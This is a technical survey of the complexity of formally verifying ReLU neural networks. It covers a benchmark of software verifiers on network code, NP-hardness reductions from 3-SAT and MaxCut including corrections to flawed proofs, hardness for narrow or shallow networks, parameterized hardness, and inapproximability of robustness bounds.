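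| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier solved 11 percent of the tasks and gave a wrong answer on 3 percent. CBMC led with 371 correct answers, but 305 of them were "unsafe", an answer it also gave wrongly 121 times. ESBMC did best among the tools that made no mistakes. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, but they ran it without changes.

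A wrong "unsafe" verdict is less serious than a wrong "safe" one, which is harder to check, because a user who gets a counterexample can run it and see that nothing goes wrong. All ten of PeSCo's wrong "safe" verdicts came from ReLU networks that encode logical formulas.

Many of the wrong "unsafe" answers were due to the C mathematics library, which contains functions such as the exponential. CBMC lets most of these functions return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a sensible range, and then reports errors that depend on impossible values. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of a real library, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the extra code made the tasks harder, and CBMC's correct answers fell from 371 to 354. Other tools rejected tasks with unsupported functions. CBMC also reported false counterexamples for networks that made no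 calls to the library, so the library was not the only cause of wrong answers.

The other main reason for failure was size. The average verifier solved 42 percent of the tasks about single layers, but less than 10 percent of the tasks in each category of complete networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks about control networks with 128 to 512 hidden units, and no other tool solved any of them. No tool solved any of the 35 tasks about networks that estimate probability densities.

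The approach can be inefficient on networks that encode logical formulas. ESBMC solved all 12 tasks with five logical variables, four of the 12 with eight variables, and none with 13 or more. A formula with 13 variables has only 8,192 possible assignments, so a simple program could try them all in a fraction of a second. ESBMC instead has to account for 32-bit inputs anywhere between 0 and 1 and for the rounding of every operation.

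These results may partly reflect a lack of attention to this kind of code. When Manino and colleagues ran older versions of ESBMC on the same 912 tasks, the 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers. Many of these came from a bug in a method for proving loops correct, and the developers found the bug only after the first benchmark appeared. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers. Progress has been uneven since then. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks with ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

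Specialised network verifiers can handle much larger networks. According to Manino and colleagues, the best ones can check robustness for some networks with more than a million units. However, they usually assume exact real arithmetic, so their proofs don't automatically apply to the C code. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt these methods to floating-point arithmetic.

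## Why is the problem NP-hard?

Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-hard because every 3-SAT formula can be turned, in polynomial time, into a network and a query with the same answer. Katz and colleagues published such a reduction in 2017. One part of it fails because it lets the inputs take values halfway between true and false, but that part is easy to replace. Later proofs are simpler, and the simplest uses the same kind of network as the three-input example above.

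### Writing a formula as a network

Give the network one input per variable of the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose for now that the inputs can take no other values. Katz and colleagues build the rest of the network from three small components, which they call gadgets:

- **Negation** computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.
- **Clause** takes the values q1, q2 and q3 of three literals and computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).
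- **Conjunction** adds up the outputs of all the clause gadgets.

The clause gadget outputs 0 if all three literals are false. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1, however many are true. Without the ReLU, the network would only count true literals, and a clause with three of them could make up for a clause with none. With the ReLU, the total for a formula with m clauses is m exactly when every clause is true. The query is therefore whether the output can equal m.

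Take Cook's formula from the first section:

(P or Q or R) and (not P or Q or not R) and (P or not Q or S) and (not P or not R or not S)

If P and Q are true and R and S are false, the literals in the four clauses add up to 2, 2, 1 and 2, so all four gadgets output 1 and the total is 4. If P and R are true and Q and S are false, the sums are 2, 0, 2 and 1, so the second gadget outputs 0 and the total is 3.

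The network needs one ReLU per clause, so writing it down takes little longer than writing down the formula.

### The inputs are real numbers

The linear inequalities that define the input region of a reachability query cannot restrict each input to exactly 0 or 1. If they hold at two points, they also hold everywhere on the line segment between them, so any region that contains x = 0 and x = 1 also contains x = 1/2.

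This breaks the reduction, because setting every input to 1/2 makes every formula look satisfiable. At x = 1/2, both x and 1 − x equal 1/2, so the three literals of any clause add up to 3/2 and the clause gadget outputs 1.

Katz and colleagues knew that they had to exclude such inputs. They limited each input to the range from 0 to 1 and attached a further gadget to it, which computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

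for a very small ε. The query requires the output of this gadget to lie between 0 and ε. According to their proof, this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1, and the rest of the argument relies on that.

Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the claim is false. At x = 2ε, the gadget outputs 0, which the query allows. For any ε up to 1/2, the query allows the gadget's output at every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, the output is 0.1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.1, stays there until x = 0.9, and rises back to 0.1 at x = 1, never leaving the permitted range. Setting all inputs to 1/2 therefore still satisfies the query, so its answer is yes even for unsatisfiable formulas.

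Sälzer and Lange also found a fault in another published proof, by Ruan and colleagues, which used the sign of a number as its truth value. Two numbers with the same sign can end up with different signs when the same amount is added to both. For example, adding 2 to −3 and −1 gives −1 and 1.

### Three ways to repair the gadget

Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty gadget with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which two ReLUs can compute as

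max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2.

This equals −x when x is below 1/2 and x − 1 otherwise, so it is zero exactly when x is 0 or 1. The repaired query requires this output to be zero for every input and the clause total to be m. If the formula is satisfiable, any satisfying assignment is a witness. Conversely, every input in a witness must be 0 or 1, and the clause total then guarantees that these values satisfy the formula. The proof no longer needs to restrict inputs to between 0 and 1, because the gadget also rules out values outside that range.

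Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired the reduction differently in the journal version of their paper, as Sälzer and Lange acknowledge. They kept the gadget but required its output to lie between ε/2 and ε, which holds only when x is within ε/2 of 0 or 1. The inputs can still differ slightly from 0 or 1, so a clause with three false literals can output as much as 3ε/2, and a true clause as little as 1 − ε/2. If ε is less than 2/(m + 3), the clause outputs add up to at least m(1 − ε/2) only if every clause is true.

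Manino and colleagues point out the same flaw and offer a third gadget, x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is also zero only at 0 and 1. Because it is never negative for x between 0 and 1, one can add up the gadgets of all inputs and require only that the sum be zero.

They used this version to generate the logical-formula networks in their benchmark for software verifiers. The benchmark has 96 of these tasks, with 5 to 144 variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. They constructed each formula so that they knew the answer without solving it. For a satisfiable formula, they chose the values first and then drew random clauses that those values satisfy. For an unsatisfiable one, they started from the contradiction "X and not X" and repeatedly replaced a clause C with the two clauses "C or Y" and "C or not Y", which together are equivalent to C.

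### A version with one hidden layer

The repaired network has several layers and a separate output for each input's gadget. In their 2022 paper, Sälzer and Lange reduce this to one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the new network computes

y = (sum over all variables of |xi − 1/2|) − (sum over all clauses of max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)).

Each absolute value needs two ReLUs and each clause needs one, for a total of 2n + m. Negations need no extra ReLUs because they only change the weights and constant in a clause's ReLU. For example, the ReLU for the clause (not P or Q or not R) computes max(0, P − Q + R − 1).

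The query is whether y can equal n/2 when every input is between 0 and 1. Each |xi − 1/2| is at most 1/2, and equals 1/2 only when xi is 0 or 1. The first sum is therefore at most n/2, with equality only when all inputs are 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and for such inputs it is zero exactly when every clause contains a true literal. So y can equal n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For Cook's formula, this gives a network with 12 ReLUs and a target of 2.

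The smallest unsatisfiable formula with three different variables in each clause consists of all eight clauses that contain X1, X2 and X3, each either negated or not, from (X1 or X2 or X3) to (not X1 or not X2 or not X3). Every choice of values makes exactly one of these clauses false. For example, if X1 and X3 are true and X2 is false, the false clause is (not X1 or X2 or not X3). The network for this formula has 2·3 + 8 = 14 ReLUs and cannot reach its target of 3/2.

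| Input | First sum | Second sum | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other six corners of the cube also give 1/2. The midpoint, which made the original reduction fail, still satisfies all eight clause units, but the first sum is now zero there.

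No other point gives a y above 1/2. Suppose all three inputs are at most 1/2, and let s be their sum. The first sum is 3/2 − s. The unit for (X1 or X2 or X3) subtracts at least 1 − s, and the other units can only subtract more, so y is at most 1/2. Replacing any input above 1/2 with 1 minus itself only swaps the eight clauses with one another, so the same argument covers the remaining cases.

Deleting the clause (X1 or X2 or X3) removes one hidden unit, which leaves 13 ReLUs, and changes the answer from no to yes. The remaining seven clauses have exactly one solution, with all three variables false, and the network reaches 3/2 only at (0, 0, 0).

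The gap between 1/2 and 3/2 is not special to this formula. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, analyses a related network by rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the same idea works here. If the rounded values make some clause false, each literal in that clause is as far above 0 as its variable is from its rounded value. Whatever the clause unit saves by moving away from the corner, the first sum loses at least as much. So if every clause has three different variables, y is at most n/2 − 1 at any input that does not round to a solution. An unsatisfiable formula therefore misses the target by at least 1, and the proof does not depend on an exact equality that a tiny rounding error could destroy. (Proofs about approximation and noise need a gap that grows with the formula.)

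The same bound shows how poorly random testing can work. Suppose a formula with 50 variables has exactly one solution. The output exceeds 24 only at inputs that round to that solution, and a uniformly random input rounds to it with probability 1/2^50, about one in 10^15.

Searching for a witness also means searching for a solution. The two ReLUs for xi indicate whether xi is above or below 1/2, so when a verifier fixes which of them is active, it assigns a truth value to Xi.

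### A shorter proof from graphs

Another reduction starts from *MaxCut*, an NP-hard problem about graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. The problem is to decide whether a graph has a cut of at least a given size k.

Soltanalian describes the corresponding network, which has one input xi between 0 and 1 for each node and computes the sum of |xi − xj| over all edges. Each edge needs two ReLUs, max(0, xi − xj) and max(0, xj − xi). All weights are 1, −1 or 0, and every added constant is zero.

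When all inputs are 0 or 1, they divide the nodes into two groups. An edge contributes 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the output is the size of the cut. It remains to show that no fractional input gives a larger output than the largest cut.

If we fix all inputs except one, the output is a sum of absolute values in the remaining input. Such a sum is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points, so its largest value on the interval from 0 to 1 is at one of the ends. We can therefore move that input to 0 or 1 without lowering the output, and then do the same with each of the others. Once every input is 0 or 1, we have a cut at least as large as the original output. The network's maximum is therefore the size of the largest cut, and the query "can the output be at least k?" has the same answer as the MaxCut question.

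The three-input network from the earlier sections, |x1 − x2| + |x2 − x3| + |x1 − x3|, is the network for a triangle. At (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) its output is 1.4. Moving x1 to 0 raises this to 1.8, and moving x2 to 1 raises it to 2. The value of x3 then doesn't affect the output, so we can set it to 0, which puts node 2 in one group and nodes 1 and 3 in the other.

This also explains why the maximum is 2. With three nodes and two groups, two nodes must share a group, so at least one of the triangle's edges lies inside a group. The pattern-by-pattern procedure needed 64 linear programs to find the same maximum. But this shorter argument relies on the graph being a triangle, and no fast method is known that finds the largest cut of every graph.

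This proof doesn't need a gadget to force the inputs to 0 or 1, because a convex function on a cube always attains its maximum at a corner. Each clause gadget of Katz and colleagues instead computes a concave function, the smaller of 1 and the sum of its literals. The value of a concave function at the average of two inputs is never below the average of its values at those inputs, which is why the midpoint gave such high values in the original construction.

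Convexity also makes the opposite query easy. A single linear program finds the *smallest* output of a network like this, even under further linear constraints on the inputs. It has a variable t for each edge, with t ≥ xi − xj and t ≥ xj − xi, and minimises the sum of these variables. This method fails for the largest output because the constraints put no upper bound on t. Deciding whether the network's output can be k or less therefore takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it can be k or more is NP-hard.

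Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) also use a graph in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* to show that it is hard to decide whether a ReLU layer ever gives two different input vectors the same output. They build a layer from a directed graph, with one ReLU of a difference between two inputs for each arrow. As in the triangle network, the order of the inputs determines which units are active.

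### Hard networks and trained networks

If P ≠ NP, these reductions imply that every sound and complete verifier needs more than polynomial time on some networks. The hard networks may differ between verifiers, and the proofs don't identify any network that is hard for all of them.

These proofs set the network's weights directly from a formula or a graph, and the query is hard because the formula or graph is hard. An aircraft network gets its weights from training on a table of advice, and none of the reductions shows that training produces weights that encode anything like a hard formula.

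Sälzer and Lange argue that practical networks easily meet the requirements for NP-hardness, since one hidden layer and a few distinct weight values are enough. This is a good reason not to expect the usual shape of real networks to make them easy to verify. It does not show that the networks people train are among the hard ones, because a class can contain hard cases even if nearly all of its members are easy.

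The MaxCut networks illustrate this. A graph with 150 edges gives a network with 300 ReLUs, as many as one of the aircraft networks. If the graph is a tree (connected, with no cycles), we can put every pair of neighbouring nodes in opposite groups. The largest cut then contains all 150 edges, and we can find it in a single pass. Other graphs with 150 edges have no such shortcut, although their networks have the same number of units and the same three weights.

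Difficulty also depends on the rule. For the triangle network, "at most 3" follows from each of the three terms being at most 1, and a single input refutes any limit below 2. Only limits of at least 2 but below 3 require considering the terms together. Manino and colleagues note that instances usually become easier as the limit moves away from a network's true maximum error, but in their experiments this did not hold for software verifiers.

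The aircraft networks were easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues report that ignoring or discarding ReLUs during the search reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more. This result covers only one family of small networks with five inputs each, so it doesn't show that trained networks in general are easy to verify.

Soltanalian states that hardness results of this kind, including one for networks with random noise in their weights, do not predict how long a verifier will take on trained networks. Training might, for example, leave a wide margin between the outputs and the limit, or only a few ReLUs whose state is uncertain, and either could make verification much faster. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) introduces a "Difficulty Profile", a set of quantities that one can estimate to describe how hard an individual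 instance is. It also introduces a generator of test networks with adjustable difficulty and proven answers. Proven answers matter because, without them, the annual competition for network verifiers settles some disagreements between tools by majority vote.

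## Do small or simple networks escape the hardness?

Small or simple networks mostly don't escape the hardness. Reachability stays NP-hard for ReLU networks with only three different weights, with two connections into each unit, or with a single input and four units per layer. It takes polynomial time if we fix both the number of inputs and the number of layers, but both numbers appear in the exponent of the running time, so this helps with few of the networks in use.

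### Few weights and few connections

The MaxCut networks in the previous section use only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so restricting weights to these values doesn't make verification easy. Sälzer and Lange prove that, for any positive rational numbers c and d, reachability is NP-hard for networks whose weights and constants all come from the set {−c, 0, d}. This holds even if each condition involves only one input or output value. The networks in the proof have eight layers and include identity units, which output their weighted sum unchanged.

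The proof has to represent "true" and "false" using only these weights. It does so with the expression

d − c·max(0, −c·x) − c·max(0, d·x),

which is zero only at x = 1/c and x = −d/c². With the weights −2, 0 and 3, for example, these points are 1/2 and −3/4. The first stands for true and the second for false, and the query requires the expression to be zero for every variable.

If c = d, verification is NP-hard even for networks without zeros, whose weights and constants are all −c or c, provided that the input conditions may link several inputs. Sälzer and Lange pair each input x with a second input that must equal −x. A unit that gives both the same weight c receives c·x − c·x = 0 from them, as if it had no connection to either.

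For simpler conditions, hardness requires a negative weight. If no weight is negative, raising an input never lowers an output, so we can find the largest value of an output over a box of inputs by setting every input to its upper limit and running the network once.

Limiting the number of connections doesn't help much either. Reachability is NP-hard even if the network has no identity units and each unit has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. Instead of adding up three literals at once, the clause gadget then takes them in turn:

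max(0, 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − q1 − q2) − q3)).

For literals that are 0 or 1, this is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise.

With one connection per unit, each output depends on only one input and either never falls or never rises as that input grows. If each condition concerns a single input or output, every output condition limits one input to an interval, so we only have to check that the intervals for each input overlap.

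But the problem is NP-hard again if the limit of one connection applies only to the ReLUs and identity units may add up many values. Sälzer and Lange's proof of this needs a small correction. It leaves the inputs unbounded and requires the sum of |xi − 1/2| − 1/2 over all variables to be zero, so one large input can offset several fractional ones. For example, the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the previous section remains unsatisfiable with the added clause (X1 or X2 or X4), but x1 = x2 = x3 = 1/2 and x4 = 5/2 meet every condition of the query. Limiting the inputs to between 0 and 1 repairs the proof, because no term can then be positive.

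### One input and four units per layer

All these proofs use at least one input for each variable of the formula, so they don't rule out that networks with few inputs are easy. However, a deep network can be complicated even with one input. Consider

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the result into a second copy of t gives two such peaks, and each further copy doubles the number again. Twenty copies need only 40 ReLUs, but their output consists of 2^20 straight pieces, which is more than a million.

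Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found an early sign that one input is enough for hardness. They study neural additive models, which add up the outputs of several one-input networks. They prove that, when the inputs are real numbers, it is coNP-hard to check whether fixing some of them guarantees the model's decision. The check only requires the smallest or largest output of each network whose input is not fixed. We can find these outputs separately and add them up, so the difficulty must already be present in one-input networks.

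*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachability is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four units per hidden layer. The number of layers grows roughly as the number of variables times the number of clauses.

The proof stores all the truth values in the base-4 digits of the input, with a 1 for each true variable and a 3 for each false one. If P is true and Q is false, the input is 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

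Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, but the output of a ReLU network can't jump. In the base-4 encoding, inputs that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and inputs that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. No valid input lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so a continuous function can use this gap to rise from 1 to 3:

- lead(x) = 1 if x is at most 1/2
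- lead(x) = 8x − 3 if x is between 1/2 and 3/4
- lead(x) = 3 if x is at least 3/4

The expression 4x − lead(x) then removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left. For 7/16, it gives 7/4 − 1 = 3/4, which is 0.3 in base 4.

The network carries x and a second number p, which starts at 0, and does the following for each clause:

1. Replace p with 3/4 + p/4. This puts a 3 in the first base-4 place of p and moves its earlier digits down.
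2. Extract the first digit of x. If it makes one of the clause's literals true and p is at least 3/4, subtract 3/4 from p.
3. Move that digit to the end of x, and repeat from step 2 until all n digits have had their turn. By then x has its original value again.

At the end, p has a digit 3 for each false clause and a 0 for each true one, so p = 0 exactly when x encodes a solution. For the formula (P or not Q) and (not P or Q), the results are:

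| P | Q | Input x | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 5/16 | 0 |
| true | false | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| false | true | 13/16 | 3/16 |
| false | false | 15/16 | 0 |

This takes three units per layer, two for the current calculation and one to carry the other number. Reachability is therefore NP-complete at width 3 when inputs are restricted to valid encodings.

### Finding the valid encodings

A reachability query can't restrict the input to valid encodings, because its input region is a whole interval. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain a digit 0 or 2 or have too many digits. To detect them, Bournez and colleagues repeatedly apply a map F:

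- F(x) = 4x − 1 if the first digit of x is 1
- F(x) = 4x − 3 if the first digit is 3, or if x = 1
- F(x) = 1 if the first digit is 0 or 2

Each application removes a valid digit. An invalid digit sends the value to 1, where it stays because F(1) = 1. After n applications, the result is zero only if x has exactly n base-4 digits, each 1 or 3. For example, 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4, goes to 3/4 and then to 0, but 3/8, which is 0.12, goes to 1/2 and then to 1. So applying one small map n times gives zero at 2^n separate points.

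F has two jumps, at 1/4 and 3/4, where it drops from 1 to 0. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep line over a short interval of length ε just before it. Two units per layer can compute this continuous version, but the change adds false zeros. For n = 2, the input 1/4 − 3ε/4 lies on the first steep line. The continuous map sends this input to 3/4 and then to 0, although the input isn't a valid encoding.

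Every false zero lies within ε of a valid encoding with n digits or fewer. This one is close to 1/4, or 0.1 in base 4. Before the clause steps, another part of the network fills in missing digits with 1s, which turns the false zero into almost exactly 0.11. Since 0.11 encodes an actual choice of truth values, it makes some clause false if the formula is unsatisfiable, as every other choice does.

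The small remaining difference must not hide the false clause, but later layers can magnify this difference by a factor of up to about 4^(m² + 2mn) for m clauses and n variables. The proof therefore sets ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2), which takes only polynomially many digits to write down. The fourth unit in each layer carries the result of the repeated map past the clause steps, and the final output is that result plus the number of false clauses. The output is zero at every solution. If the formula has no solution, the output is at least 1/2 for every input.

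Verification takes polynomial time when each layer has one unit. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the network's output never changes direction, so it takes exactly the values between the outputs at 0 and 1. Running the network on those two inputs is enough to find its full range of outputs.

It is unknown whether the problem is NP-hard at widths 2 and 3 when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. At width 3, no unit is left to carry the result of the map, and using that result as the starting value of p gives wrong answers for some inputs. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard at width 2. It is also NP-hard for any width limit above 4, since we can add unused units to a network of width 4.

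The proof relies on exact arithmetic. For Cook's formula, which has four variables and four clauses, ε is 4^−62, or about 5 × 10^−38. In double precision, 1/4 − ε rounds to 1/4, so the steep line disappears. A double-precision input can also hold the digits of only about 26 variables, and a computer can quickly try all 67 million assignments of a formula that small. The result therefore doesn't mean that one-input networks are hard to verify on real computers.

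### Few inputs and few layers

The one-input proof relies on networks with many layers, and the earlier proofs rely on networks with many inputs. If a network has few inputs and few layers, most activation patterns never occur, and we can list the ones that do.

In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches between active and inactive where its weighted sum is zero. This happens at a point if the network has one input, along a line if it has two, and on a *hyperplane* in general. A hundred points cut a line into at most 101 intervals. More generally, n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

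C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The table shows this limit for 100 ReLUs, along with the time needed to solve one linear program per region at a thousand per second:

| Inputs | Regions, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 | about 600 years |
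| 100 or more | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 4 × 10^19 years |

In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry use this count to bound the running time of a verification algorithm. Known methods list the regions without going through all 2^n patterns, and the network is linear on each region. Verifying a network with one hidden layer therefore takes polynomial time in the number of units, if the number of inputs, the number of outputs, and the two sets of constraints stay fixed.

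They prove the same for *two-level lattice networks*. These compute several linear functions, take the smallest value within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minima. The output can switch from one linear function to another only where the two are equal, so with k linear functions, the switches lie on at most k(k − 1)/2 hyperplanes.

Ferlez and Shoukry conclude that verification is not inherently hard as a function of network size, but the one-input result shows that this holds only for their two kinds of network. They also point out that a lattice network may need exponentially more units than a deep network that computes the same function. The 20 copies of t above need only 40 ReLUs, but a lattice network would need over a million linear functions to compute the same function.

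*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the enumeration for any number of layers. Within each region of the first layer, the second layer's weighted sums are linear, so its units again cut the region with hyperplanes. With d inputs, at most n units per layer and l layers including the output layer, this produces about n^((l−1)d) regions.

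The algorithm can discard pieces without volume because the remaining regions, together with their boundaries, cover all inputs. For the three-input network from the earlier sections, it solves six linear programs instead of 64.

The aircraft networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Fifty hyperplanes cut five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so six layers could produce up to 2,369,936^6, or about 2 × 10^38. This is much less than 2^300 but still far too many to check one by one. If all 300 ReLUs were in a single layer, there would be at most about 2 × 10^10 regions.

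### Can the exponent be avoided?

The enumeration takes polynomial time for any fixed d and l, but the exponent grows with both. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in d if some algorithm solves it in at most f(d)·N^c steps, where N is the size of the instance, c is a constant that doesn't depend on d, and f can be any function. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^d·N² steps needs about a billion steps, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30.

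Some questions about networks are fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues cite an algorithm that determines whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. If d is the input dimension, the running time is (d + 1)^d times a polynomial whose degree doesn't depend on d. For d = 5, the first factor is only 7,776.

Verification probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm. The evidence comes from the *W-hierarchy*, a sequence of problem classes W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before. A typical problem in W[1] is to find a *clique* of size k in a graph, meaning k nodes that are all joined to each other. Trying every group of k nodes takes about n^k steps for a graph with n nodes, and no known algorithm removes k from the exponent. The higher classes involve logical circuits with more levels of "and" and "or". A problem is W[1]-hard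 if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1]. Researchers widely believe that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. They reduce from a version of the clique problem in which each node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The number of inputs has to depend only on k, however large the graph is, so the usual reductions from 3-SAT don't help.

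Their network has one input for each colour. They number the nodes so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. With three colours and two nodes of each, the numbers could be 1 and 2 for red, 4 and 8 for green, and 13 and 21 for blue. The network's output is a sum of spikes, which are functions that rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 within a narrow range:

- For each node, a spike at its number, applied to the input for its colour. Three ReLUs can compute it as 8·max(0, t + 1/8) − 16·max(0, t) + 8·max(0, t − 1/8), where t is the input minus the node's number.
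- For each edge, a slightly wider spike at the sum of its two nodes' numbers, applied to the sum of the inputs for their colours.

If edges join nodes 1, 4 and 13 to each other, the input (1, 4, 13) hits three node spikes and three edge spikes, and the output is 6. If the graph has no clique with all three colours, every input misses at least one spike, so the output is at most 5. After subtracting 5, the output can be positive exactly when the graph has such a clique.

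The result is stronger for deeper networks. With l layers, the problem is W[l−1]-hard in d, because the additional layers can evaluate more levels of "and" and "or". If the parameter is instead the number of layers, the problem is hard for every level W[1], W[2] and so on, even with a single input.

Froese and colleagues also used the exponential time hypothesis to argue that the enumeration is close to optimal. If the hypothesis were true, the exponent of every algorithm would have to grow at least in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers. But the hypothesis was refuted a month after they last revised their paper in September 2026, so it no longer supports this conclusion. Their reduction still shows that a verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than d would give a clique algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than k. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't directly provide such a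 verifier or such a clique algorithm.

The W[1]-hardness doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, but that could still be true if the hypothesis is false.

### Which networks in use are easy to verify?

Small controllers come closest to the easy cases, because they often have few inputs. Verifying a controller with five inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs by enumeration would take at most about a day, and several computers could share the work. Ferlez and Shoukry intend their verifier for lattice networks for such uses, and its running time grew polynomially in their experiments. But an engineer would have to choose one of these designs from the start. For the aircraft networks, which have equally few inputs but six hidden layers, enumeration gives no useful guarantee on running time.

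Image classifiers have many more inputs. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, and a robustness query usually lets all of them vary, so a hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can have all 2^100 activation patterns. Verification also takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is fixed, but this doesn't help with networks that have hundreds of them. Sälzer and Lange consider it unlikely that anyone will find a practically relevant class of networks and specifications that can be verified in polynomial time.

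The size of the enumeration depends on the dimension of the query's input region, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs. Suppose the query is only about whether making a picture uniformly brighter can change its label. All 784 inputs then move together along a line, and a hidden layer of 100 ReLUs divides that line into at most 101 intervals, regardless of the number of pixels.

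## Does allowing approximation or random noise help?

In the worst case, neither approximation nor random noise makes ReLU networks easy to verify. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the smallest input change that flips an output, or the largest output over a region, to within a guaranteed factor on every network. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, verification stays hard even after adding a little random noise to all the weights. Fast methods can still prove useful bounds for particular networks, because these results only rule out guarantees that hold for all networks.

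### The smallest change that flips an output

We could estimate the size r0 of the smallest change that alters a network's answer, instead of running a robustness query for one fixed size of change. An algorithm with *approximation ratio* α returns a number r between r0/α and r0, so no change smaller than r can alter the answer.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that even this is hard in the *l1 norm*, which measures a change by adding up the absolute changes to all inputs. The proof is a reduction from *Set Cover*, where the task is to cover n elements using as few as possible of d given sets that together contain them all. A greedy method, which always takes the set with the most uncovered elements, comes within a factor of about ln n of the optimum. In 2014, Dinur and Steurer completed the proof that, unless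 P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows.

The network has one input u_j for each set and does the following:

1. For each set, it computes t_j = max(0, u_j − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − u_j), which is positive only if u_j is above 1 − 1/d.
2. For each element, it takes the largest t_j among the sets that contain the element.
3. It outputs the smallest of these n values.

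ReLUs can compute the maxima and minima, as the first example network did for two inputs. When all inputs are 0, the output is −1/d. The question is how far the inputs must move from 0 before the output becomes positive.

The output is positive exactly when every element belongs to a set whose input is above 1 − 1/d. These sets form a cover, and each adds more than 1 − 1/d to the total change. The smallest change is therefore just above 1 − 1/d times the size of the smallest cover, so an algorithm that estimates either quantity within a factor of α also does so for the other. Dividing the greedy method's upper bound by α gives the lower bound a verifier needs, and multiplying a lower bound by α gives an upper bound.

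For example, take the elements 1 to 5 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. The first and last sets together cover everything, and no single set does. Raising the inputs for those two sets to just above 3/4 makes the output positive, and the inputs then sum to just above 1.5. Setting all four inputs to 1/2 only brings the output to 0, although they add up to 2. If step 2 used a sum instead of a maximum, several half-chosen sets could cover an element together, which is how fractional inputs broke the original reduction from 3-SAT.

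In the theorem statement, n is the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements. The network has more ReLUs than that, because it needs two for each set and others for the maxima and minima. The total number N of ReLUs is polynomial in n in the hard instances, so the proof rules out a ratio of c·ln N for some constant c > 0, rather than (1 − o(1))·ln N.

The proof also covers only the l1 norm. The usual robustness box limits the largest change to any single input, and this network is easy to verify under that limit. Raising every input to just above 1 − 1/d selects all the sets, which always works, and no smaller change works.

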